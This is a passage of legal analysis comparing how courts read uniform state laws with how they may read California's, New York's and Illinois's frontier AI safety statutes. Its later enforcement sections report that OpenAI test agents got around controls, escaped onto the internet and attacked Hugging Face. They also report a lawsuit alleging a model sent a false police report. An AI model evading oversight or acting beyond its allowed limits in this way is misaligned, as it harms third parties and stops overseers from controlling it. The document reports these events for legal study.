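Courts also came to disagree about some of the new wording. A "temporary absence" doesn't interrupt the six months that make a state the home state, but courts differ over what counts as temporary. Some emphasize what the parents intended, while others weigh all the circumstances. These disputes are smaller than the old ones because judges now agree that the home state comes first, though reaching that agreement took 29 years, a federal statute and a complete redraft.

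### The Negotiable Instruments Law

The Negotiable Instruments Law, the Commission's early success, governed cheques and promissory notes. The Commission recommended it in 1896, and fifteen states had adopted it by December 1900, according to *The Uniform Commercial Code Comes of Age*. The rest followed over the next quarter-century. Much of the disagreement among state courts over what the law meant came from judges who didn't read it.

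One dispute concerned restrictive indorsements. When the holder of a cheque signs the back and writes "for collection", the receiving bank usually becomes the holder's agent to collect the money and does not own the cheque outright. A Missouri court ruled on such an indorsement in 1904, before the new law applied there. The law plainly changed the rule, as Hargest (1927) explains in *Keeping the Uniform State Laws Uniform*, but Missouri judges followed the 1904 decision in three cases between 1910 and 1916 without mentioning the statute. Arkansas courts overruled a similar 1908 precedent in 1926 because it predated the law.

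The Missouri judges hadn't found a gap in the text and filled it with local policy, as Flaum and Fybel did. They followed precedent and never got as far as the text. Hargest reported a survey showing how common this was:

| Uniform act | Cases in which courts ignored it | Cases in which courts cited it | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiable Instruments | 689 | 1,717 | 29% |
| Sales | 353 | 941 | 27% |
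| Warehouse Receipts | 70 | 109 | 39% |
| Partnership | 59 | 78 | 43% |
| Bills of Lading | 12 | 85 | 12% |

These figures measure neglect of the act, which isn't quite the same as conflict among courts. A judge could ignore the act and still reach the result it required, or cite it and misread it. A count of the sections of the Negotiable Instruments Law that courts had interpreted in conflicting ways would be more useful, but Hargest did not make one.

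Judges may be more likely to ignore a uniform act when they already have older cases to rely on. Courts ignored the partnership act most often, and partnership already had a large body of judge-made law. They never failed to cite the Uniform Limited Partnership Act, which covers a form of business that exists only because statutes create it. Hargest doesn't say how many cases arose under that act, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

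Resolving conflicts of this kind was one of the tasks facing the drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code in the 1940s. While the Code was still in preparation, Taylor wrote in *Indorsements for Collection* that the existing section on restrictive indorsements had produced "a perplexing confusion and conflict of decisions". At that stage the drafters had dropped the word "restrictive". The version that states enacted restored it and listed the phrases that people actually put on cheques, including "for collection" and "for deposit", so that a judge could match the words on a cheque to the words in the statute.

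*Commercial Code Should Not Be Adopted* (1953), an article opposing the Code in Ohio, calculated that 63 percent of the Code by volume re-enacted five uniform laws that Ohio already had, in almost entirely new language. Courts had disagreed about some of the old sentences but had settled the meaning of many others. Redrafting both kinds left lawyers unsure which of the old decisions still applied.

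### Why some shared words keep a shared meaning

Courts in different states might agree more easily when a law's rules are precise, when businesses use the law constantly and want it to be predictable, or when states have no strong policies of their own on the subject.

The Uniform Commercial Code's rules on secured loans are good evidence that precise wording helps courts read the same law the same way. A lender files a public notice under the borrower's name so that other lenders can find it. The 1998 revision of Article 9 required a registered company's name to match its public registration, which left courts little to disagree about. For a person, it required only the individual's name, and courts disagreed about which name counted. In 2004 a federal bankruptcy appeals panel held that notices under "Terry" were ineffective against a Kansas borrower whose legal name was Terrance, while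 other courts accepted the name by which people commonly knew a borrower. Amendments in 2010 ended most of the disagreement by directing lenders, in most states, to the name on the borrower's driving licence. The statute, the lenders and the state policies were the same for companies and individuals, so the difference in precision probably explains most of the difference in results.

Frequent commercial users seem to matter less. Banks used the Negotiable Instruments Law every day, and courts still interpreted it inconsistently. PepsiCo, Quaker and the two lock makers were all large companies with good lawyers. A company in court wants to win, and its lawyers will argue for a reading that no other state shares if it would win the case. Frequent users may help more afterwards, by pressing legislatures to fix the text, as lenders did with Article 9.

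Local policy clearly matters, since it decided *Whyte*. Interstate child support law offers some evidence that a law stays more uniform when it avoids the policies states disagree about. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote in 1997 that its Uniform Interstate Family Support Act had achieved the uniformity that custody law lacked. That act mainly determines which state's order controls, and each state can still set the amount of support by its own guidelines, so the act avoids much of what states disagree about. But the Conference was judging its own work, only five years after approving the act. The uniformity could also have other explanations, since Congress made adoption a condition of federal child support funding in 1996 and state agencies with large caseloads apply the rules every day.

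### How the frontier AI laws compare

The rules on who must comply with the frontier AI laws are mostly precise. Courts in different states are unlikely to disagree for long about whether a company's revenue exceeded $500 million, or whether it sent a report within 72 hours, once everyone agrees when the 72 hours began. The rules on what a company must do are much less precise. The laws set no number for what counts as a "material modification" of a framework, or for how much a model must "materially contribute" to a disaster. In using such terms, the laws resemble the 1968 custody act more than the rules on company names.

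The same few developers will deal with all three laws and will want them read the same way. The banks' record suggests that this won't be enough to keep the readings uniform. A developer defending itself in Illinois has good reason to argue for a narrower reading than California's if that reading would end the case.

Judges will at least have no old decisions on frontier AI frameworks to fall back on, so they can't repeat what the Missouri courts did. But the lack of precedent also makes it harder for them to follow California. Courts generally presume that when a legislature copies another state's statute, it accepts the interpretation that state's courts had already given it, a principle that Hargest considered settled by 1927. New York and Illinois copied the TFAIA within about six months of its taking effect, too soon for California's appellate courts to have interpreted it, so judges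 there have no earlier appellate interpretation to presume their legislatures accepted.

The three states have no history of differing over cyberattacks or runaway models, but their local policies do differ on older subjects that the laws touch, such as employment. The first judge to interpret "catastrophic risk" may be hearing a whistleblower's suit in California, where courts refused to let Schlage keep Whyte from his new job. A lawyer in a framework case would surely cite that judge's interpretation, even though the whistleblower section defines the term separately.

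Courts can also disagree about what counts as a trade secret. The AI laws let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and a court would probably use its own state's law to decide what qualifies. Suppose a developer redacts the biology test score at which it adds safeguards to a model, although a competitor could estimate that score from published results. California's definition, which Fybel quotes, depends on whether the information is generally known. New York has not adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and its courts also weigh how easily others could acquire or duplicate the information. The same redaction could therefore be proper in California and improper in New York, even under identical redaction rules. Amending the AI laws to match word for word would not fix this, because the two states' trade secret laws would still differ.

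## Reasonable care, adequate mitigation and other open-ended terms

None of the three frontier AI laws requires a developer to take reasonable care. Under that standard, which comes from negligence law, a developer must act as a reasonably careful person would in the same circumstances, and each state's courts have a great deal of room to decide what that means. Legislators in California, New York and Colorado all passed AI bills with a duty of this kind, but all three states ended up with narrower laws. Some of the remaining terms are vague enough for courts to read them differently, and ordinary negligence law still applies alongside them.

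### Three broad duties that legislators passed and lost

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to stop their models from posing unreasonable risks of mass casualties and similar harms. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that still posed such a risk. The bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

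The first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes further limits, including that the harm be a probable consequence and that the developer's conduct be a substantial factor in it. Those limits would have narrowed the cases, but a judge would still have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. The 2026 amendments removed the prohibition.

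Colorado got furthest, since its governor signed the 2024 Colorado AI Act without a plan to replace it. The Act concerned discrimination rather than catastrophes. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes it as imposing a broad duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act softened this duty by presuming that a company had used reasonable care if it met more specific requirements in the Act.

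No court ever applied the duty. Attempts to reform the Act failed twice, and legislators then postponed it to June 30, 2026 (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). The governor's working group, formed in October 2025, proposed a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost unchanged. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, so the original Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon says the change removed "vague standards", while EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists the duty of care among the important safety requirements that Colorado gave up.

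The statute that replaced the Colorado AI Act also has an open-ended term. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A judge will have to decide how much influence is material, which is a narrower question than whether a company took reasonable care. The statute is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

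### The open terms that remain

The table below lists terms that appear in all three frontier AI laws, in order from those that leave judges the least discretion to those that leave them the most.

| Term | What the statute supplies | What a judge must add |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" | The company's text serves as the rule | The meaning of the company's words |
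| "Materially false or misleading statement" | The subjects that the ban covers | Whom the statement might mislead, and what would matter to them |
| Statement made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances" | Both conditions must hold | What the company should have checked first |
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | The kinds of harm and their size | How likely the harm must be |
| "Adequacy of mitigations" | No test | The whole standard, if a judge ever has to apply one |

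It is easier to judge whether a company followed its framework when the framework is specific. If the company promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, a judge can check whether they did. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, the judge must decide what counts as appropriate, which is similar to applying a reasonable care standard. SB 1047 would have required protocols with enough "detail and specificity" for an outsider to check compliance easily. The enacted laws dropped that requirement but kept penalties for broken promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise less or to use vaguer terms.

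Courts in different states could interpret even a fairly clear promise differently. Suppose a company's framework promises "independent" testing, but internal emails show that the company always meant testing by employees from another department. In contract cases, California judges consider such outside evidence when deciding whether a word is ambiguous, a rule from *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968). New York judges generally look only at the document if its meaning seems clear. A framework is not a contract, but judges have few closer models for interpreting a private document that binds its author. The emails would help the company more in California, though they could also persuade a judge there that the company had misled the public.

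Judges can borrow a good deal from securities and consumer law to decide whether a statement is materially misleading. The test in those fields is usually what a reasonable investor or consumer would think important. Statements about catastrophic risk have a more mixed audience. A developer might announce that its model gives "no meaningful help" with a cyberattack, after tests in which the model sped up expert attackers by 10 percent. Security researchers might accept that summary, while the public would probably think the model gave no help at all. None of the three laws specifies which audience's understanding counts.

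The exception for honest mistakes was a late addition to California's SB 53. The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill, and the other two states copied it. The exception applies only if the statement was reasonable as well as sincere. If an executive sincerely repeats an out-of-date test result without asking whether a newer one exists, a judge must decide whether a reasonable person would have asked. Legislators dropped the duty to take reasonable care with models, but a similar test still applies to what companies say about them.

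The laws give precise figures for how large a disaster must be to fall under "foreseeable and material risk", but no figure for how probable it must be. A one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack surely counts, while a one-in-a-million chance might be foreseeable, because engineers have thought of it, without being material. In most cases the company will decide this itself, because its framework must define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. But a judge might have to decide when a company fails to report a deceptive model, because deception is reportable only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". If experts testified that an incident raised their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one court could find the increase material because the risk had doubled, while another could find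 it immaterial because the risk had risen by only 1 in 10,000.

### Whether a framework can be too weak

The statutes mention adequate mitigation only in the list of topics that a framework must cover. A company must describe its approach to "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The company judges whether its mitigations are adequate, and the state checks that it has described how it makes that judgment.

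An attorney general who thought a framework inadequate would probably start with the penalty section. California's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes a large developer liable if it fails to publish "a compliant document". New York and Illinois use the same words. The likely result depends on what is wrong with the framework.

| Problem | Likely result once the duty is in force |
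|---|---|
| The company never publishes a framework | Violation in all three states |
| The framework omits a required topic, such as internal use of models | Violation in all three states |
| It covers each topic in one vague sentence | Uncertain, with a stronger case for the state in New York |
| It clearly describes safeguards that most experts consider weak | Probably no violation |
| It describes strong safeguards, and the company skips them | Violation in all three states |

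The history of the bills strengthens New York's case against a vague framework. An earlier version of SB 53, whose digest appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a protocol that described the company's testing "in specific detail". California's legislators removed those words, so a company defending a vague framework there could argue that they considered requiring detail and decided against it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", so the same argument would hurt the company in New York.

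Weak safeguards are harder to challenge. A state could argue that a document whose safeguards would not work doesn't meet the definition of a framework, which all three laws describe as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. California's attorney general could also cite two other passages in the text that AGORA archives. One requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the other is a legislative finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". New York copied the finding but not the requirement. Illinois copied neither, although a general Illinois statute provides that courts should read all the state's laws liberally.

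The company would have the better argument. Legislative findings explain why a legislature acted and don't normally create duties. The operative text requires a description, and courts tend to read penalties narrowly when a statute doesn't clearly warn of them. New York's legislators also removed a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, which suggests they didn't mean to keep an implied one. A framework in which the company said it would apply no mitigations at all might fail the definition. Otherwise, a judge in any of the three states would probably refuse to rule on how good the safeguards are.

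Illinois comes closest to having an outsider assess a company's compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, an auditor must produce "a detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls and recommend improvements where it finds material deviations. But the company can be penalized only for failing to have an audit, not for receiving a bad one. The auditor reports on substantial compliance with the framework, while the attorney general can sue over any failure to comply. A company could therefore pass its audit and still be sued over a deviation the auditor thought minor.

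Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the TFAIA "vague" on safety and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". That describes the duty to publish fairly but understates the duty to comply, which turns the intentions into enforceable rules. In practice, it is hard to find out whether companies follow them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

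### How courts decide what reasonable care requires

All three laws leave existing legal duties in place. If a frontier model contributed to an attack on a hospital's computers and patients died, their families could still sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the deaths.

Courts consider what others in the industry do when deciding whether a company breached its duty, but they aren't bound by it. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Radio forecasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners didn't supply one, so the tugs' owners argued that they had met the standard of their trade. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly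 lagged" in adopting a useful device.

Industry custom is an awkward guide for frontier AI because so few companies set it. If four of the five leading developers stopped testing models for a certain danger, industry practice would change within months, perhaps because of competition rather than new evidence about safety. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could find all four careless, while a court in another state could decide they were right to stop.

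Hand later offered a way to reason about this without relying on custom. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

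B < P × L.

Strictly, P should be how much the precaution lowers the probability, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. A $10,000 safeguard that cuts the chance of a $5 million loss by one percentage point prevents an expected loss of $50,000, so a careful company would pay for it.

Judges rarely do this arithmetic, and juries usually don't see it. In most negligence trials the judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. Under the standard instructions in California, New York and Illinois, which differ slightly in wording, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. They give no reasons for their verdict. Two juries in Chicago could disagree about the same safeguard, and neither verdict would bind the next jury. Lasting differences between states are therefore more likely to come from judges' rulings on duty, which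 appellate courts explain in writing.

(A state's suit for penalties under the AI laws might not have a jury. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that judges alone decide the state's penalty suits under its unfair competition law. But it relied partly on features of that law that the TFAIA lacks.)

### Duty and economic loss in the three states

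The highest courts of all three states have given three different answers on whether an employer owes a duty to a worker's relative who breathed in asbestos from the worker's clothes at home. They agree, however, on whether the party that caused an accident owes a duty to businesses that lost income but suffered no property damage.

| State | Duty to the worker's relative | Business that lost only income | Effect of breaking a safety statute |
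|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if they lived in the worker's household (*Kesner*, 2016) | Cannot recover (*Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, 2019) | The court presumes negligence, but the defendant can rebut this |
| New York | No (*New York City Asbestos Litigation*, 2005) | Cannot recover (*532 Madison*, 2001) | Negligence in itself |
| Illinois | Only if the harm was foreseeable at the time (*Simpkins*, 2012) | Cannot recover (*Chicago Flood*, 1997) | Evidence of negligence, which the jury weighs |

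The asbestos rulings reflect how each state approaches duty. A California statute makes people responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, and the state's courts make exceptions only where policy clearly justifies them. New York's courts worry more about unlimited liability, and hold that foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty. Illinois judges weigh how foreseeable and how likely the injury was, the burden of preventing it, and the consequences of placing that burden on the defendant. Three of those factors closely resemble Hand's formula, but in Illinois a judge considers them before any jury does.

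The same differences between New York and California law would affect a suit by the victim of a criminal who misused a frontier model. In New York, the developer's best precedent might be *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which the Court of Appeals held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in marketing and distribution. California courts also hesitate to hold one person liable for another's crime, but they are more willing to do so if the defendant's own conduct increased the risk. A plaintiff there would argue that releasing the model without a safeguard increased the risk.

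The plaintiff would also want to use the AI laws as evidence. If the developer had skipped a test it had promised in its framework, it would have broken a statute, and the last column of the table suggests that this violation would help the plaintiff most in New York and least in Illinois. The developer would reply that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over violations. The plaintiff could answer that this is a negligence suit, and that both laws preserve rights under existing law. Neither argument is obviously right. Of the three states' laws, only New York's expressly preserves a large developer's freedom to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

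A difference on one point, such as economic loss, could decide a case. In a hypothetical case, a developer leaves out a $40 million safeguard against automated hacking that would have lowered the chance of a disastrous attack by one percentage point. The attack would have caused $2 billion in injuries and property damage, plus $3 billion in lost income for businesses whose property was undamaged.

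- A court that counts the whole $5 billion multiplies it by 1 percent and gets $50 million. That is more than the safeguard's cost, so the developer was negligent.
- A court that excludes the lost income counts $2 billion and gets $20 million. The developer was not negligent.

This disagreement could still arise in the three states, even though none of them lets such businesses recover. The decisions barring recovery determine who can collect money, not whether a court should ignore $3 billion of harm when it asks how careful the developer should have been. A judge could reasonably count losses to society that no plaintiff can claim, or could decide that a company owes no care to people who can't sue it.

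The probability matters even more. The developer is negligent if the safeguard lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points with the full $5 billion at stake, or by more than 2 points with $2 billion. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk routinely differ by a factor of ten or more, so courts that agreed about economic loss could still reach opposite results because they heard different witnesses.

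The AI statutes raise a related problem because a catastrophic risk can involve $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", including intangible property. Destroyed records or stolen cryptocurrency would probably count, but the statutes expressly exclude a fall in the value of shares. It is less clear whether sales that shops lose while a payment network is down would count. A judge who looked to state law on economic loss would probably exclude them, reasoning that the shops never owned those sales.

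### Reasonable security in data protection law

The closest precedent is the duty to protect personal data. California has required "reasonable security procedures and practices" since the mid-2000s, Illinois has required "reasonable security measures" since 2017, and New York has required "reasonable safeguards" since 2020. The wording varies, but all three states require companies to take sensible precautions against attackers without listing every precaution in the basic rule.

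Judges have applied reasoning like Hand's formula to similar duties. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers had broken into a hotel company's systems three times. The company argued that federal law, which bans unfair business practices in general terms, had not given it fair notice of what security it needed. A federal appeals court disagreed and said the company should have weighed the probability and size of the harm to customers against the cost of better security.

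Officials defined the standard more specifically than courts did. In a 2016 report on data breaches, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, pointed to twenty security controls published by the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, such as keeping an inventory of devices and limiting administrators' access. She concluded that failing to adopt all the controls that applied to an organization "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". The report was guidance, not a regulation, but it gave companies a list to check. The Center reorganized the list into eighteen controls in 2021.

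New York put more of the detail into law. Its statute gives examples of reasonable safeguards, such as training employees and choosing capable service providers. It also treats a company as compliant if it meets certain other rules, including the cybersecurity regulation of the state's Department of Financial Services, which requires many financial firms to appoint a security chief and use multi-factor authentication. The same department houses the new RAISE office, so New York's AI regulator has colleagues with experience of turning a general duty into specific ones. (Some states, starting with Ohio in 2018, went further and gave companies that follow recognized technical standards a defence in court.)

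Settlements spread similar requirements across the country. After hackers stole payment card data from the retailer Target, 47 states and the District of Columbia reached a joint $18.5 million settlement with the company in 2017. Target promised to maintain a security program under a qualified executive, separate its card data from the rest of its network and hire an outside assessor. Marriott's $52 million settlement with 49 states and the District in 2024 includes many of the same terms. A security lawyer in any state can now describe the usual requirements fairly confidently, even though few judges have ruled on them.

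States differed on whether victims could sue. California lets consumers sue over certain breaches caused by poor security, for damages originally set at $100 to $750 each. A breach of one million Californians' records could therefore cost a company at least $100 million. New York's statute doesn't let individuals sue over the same failure. An Illinois appellate court ruled in 2010 that companies had no common-law duty to safeguard personal data that could support a negligence suit, but another decided in *Flores v. Aon* (2023) that the state's 2017 security requirement had changed that. *Flores* may help plaintiffs who want to use the AISMA in a negligence suit, though the AISMA has a clause ruling out private suits and the data law did not.

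Officials in many states came to expect much the same security precautions, though the consequences of omitting them still varied by state. Officials enforcing frontier AI laws could also come to expect similar precautions, but they have less to work from. Security engineers had already written lists of controls by the time attorneys general needed them. The AI laws require companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but developers are still working out which safeguards stop a highly capable model from misbehaving, and a list written this year might look inadequate by next year.

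Data security officials also had many more cases. Companies reported 657 breaches to California's attorney general between 2012 and 2015, and because the law requires companies to notify the people affected, lawyers in any state could study what had gone wrong. Reports of critical AI safety incidents will be far rarer, and all three states exempt them from public records laws. The agencies will publish only anonymous summaries, so a lawyer in Illinois may never learn which precautions California officials thought a company should have taken.

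## Enforcement by attorneys general and agencies, and the other state laws they use

California officials have already interpreted part of the shared template. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the TFAIA's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

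That seems plainly right for most of the definition of a critical safety incident, since the attack caused no reported deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The category for deceptive models is less clear. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability, and the agents got around controls that should have kept them off the internet. An official could argue that the agents deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

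New York and Illinois will have the same category from January 1, 2027. If a similar attack happened that month, New York's office could tell developers to report it while California kept to its earlier view. The two states would then be interpreting the same sentence differently. Developers would have little reason to ask a court to settle the difference, since an extra report costs much less than a lawsuit.

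In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the TFAIA to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

### Which violations officials pursue

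An attorney general can also choose not to pursue an alleged violation. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the TFAIA by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

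The dispute is over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI wrote in its framework, and only an attorney general can sue for the penalty. If California's attorney general declines to sue, OpenAI's interpretation prevails there in practice. But that decision would not bind the attorneys general of New York and Illinois, who could sue over the same sentence once their own states' laws are in force.

State attorneys general also have different priorities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September 2026 that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Other states have concentrated on how chatbots affect their users. Florida, which has no law modeled on California's, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI,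 naming Altman personally*.

### The institutions in each state

Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, but the governor controls the agency that receives incident reports. An attorney general and an agency in the same state can therefore disagree about what a term means.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods, collects incident reports under the TFAIA but can't fine anyone. The attorney general's office has far more experience suing technology companies, mostly in consumer protection and privacy cases. It is likely to approach a framework case the same way, by asking what the company told the public and whether it was true.

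New York's reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department examines banks and insurers, and often ends investigations with a consent order, a settlement in which the company pays a penalty and accepts continuing duties. In 2022 it fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly over cybersecurity failings, and made it hire an independent consultant. The department had leverage over Robinhood because the company needed its licence. Frontier developers don't need a licence from the department, so the AI office, which got its first full-time employee only in 2026, will have to rely more on its power to make rules. New York's attorney general also announced an AI unit in November 2026. The unit has no record yet, but a team that works only on AI will probably bring more cases than a general consumer bureau would.

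The Illinois agency prepares for tornadoes and floods, and has also handled nuclear safety since 2003, when it absorbed the state department that monitored Illinois's nuclear power stations. Its staff know how to supervise a company that runs a dangerous technology. But the AISMA gives the agency no general power to make rules, so that experience may affect the questions it asks more than it affects companies' duties.

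This makes some differences between the three states likely, though it doesn't determine how they will read "catastrophic risk". A financial regulator may insist on complete files, while an emergency agency may prefer an early, rough warning, so a developer's report that satisfies one could irritate the other.

### What officials demand and what settlements require

A report of a critical safety incident can be short, but an attorney general can subpoena internal emails. What the office learns about an incident will therefore depend mostly on what it demands.

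Alabama, which also has no frontier AI law, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on August 24, 2026. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". According to Gizmodo, the state asked for every document related to the attack, details of each employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand, with a deadline of September 14. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* noted that six of the sixteen requests closely followed a letter that 15 attorneys general had sent to Altman.

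California served its own subpoena on September 30. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the state demanded more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. If Alabama gets the names of employees who objected to a test and California gets only technical summaries, the same conduct could look reckless in Alabama and unlucky in California, even under the same legal standard.

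Settlements create duties that apply to one company in one state. California has a similar binding agreement with OpenAI, under which Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's 2025 restructuring as a for-profit. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, lists among the agreement's commitments an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI removed the committee's access to test results, California could enforce the agreement whether or not OpenAI's published framework mentioned the committee. New York and Illinois, which were not parties to the agreement, would have to find a law that OpenAI had violated.

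### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two California laws in its caption. One, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other, section 3494 of the Civil Code, lets authorised public officials abate (end) a public nuisance, which is roughly a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community.

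The state argues that OpenAI deceived the public because its conduct did not match its promises. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also contrasts the number of incidents OpenAI disclosed with the number it admitted to investigators. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports these as 27 and more than 80. The state also argues that unsafe testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet.

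Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. How much that comes to depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by both defendants, the penalties come to

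80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Penalties could be very large if each misleading message to a member of the public is a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about surgical mesh. An attorney general may therefore recover more under the older law, with its maximum of $2,500 per violation, than under the TFAIA, with its maximum of $1 million.

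OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Similar failures at other laboratories might help OpenAI argue that the attack was hard to prevent, but they wouldn't do much to answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring.

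Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention the TFAIA, and the remedies that Xinhua lists include none of the TFAIA's penalties. The TFAIA could still play a part in the case, because the state can prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that the company broke another statute. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which is similar to breaching the TFAIA's duty to follow a published framework, though an internal policy is not necessarily part of that framework.

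If the state sues only for deception and nuisance, the first major suit over a loss of control could reach the California Supreme Court without any ruling on the statutory language the three states share. A ruling on what OpenAI must do during testing might still affect companies more than an interpretation of the TFAIA would.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days earlier, on November 12, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court under the same Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

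Their case is broader than Bonta's. They argue that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its models, that the models are "already autonomously breaking the law", and that the danger will grow as the models improve. They cite as evidence the companies' own warnings and incidents such as a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. They are asking for an injunction but not for money.

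A private plaintiff can probably use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce duties in the TFAIA, even though only the attorney general can sue for the TFAIA's penalties. In the leading case, *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a private company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The criminal statute on such sales gave private parties no right to sue, but the California Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the plaintiff was suing over unfair competition, and the illegal sales made the competition unfair.

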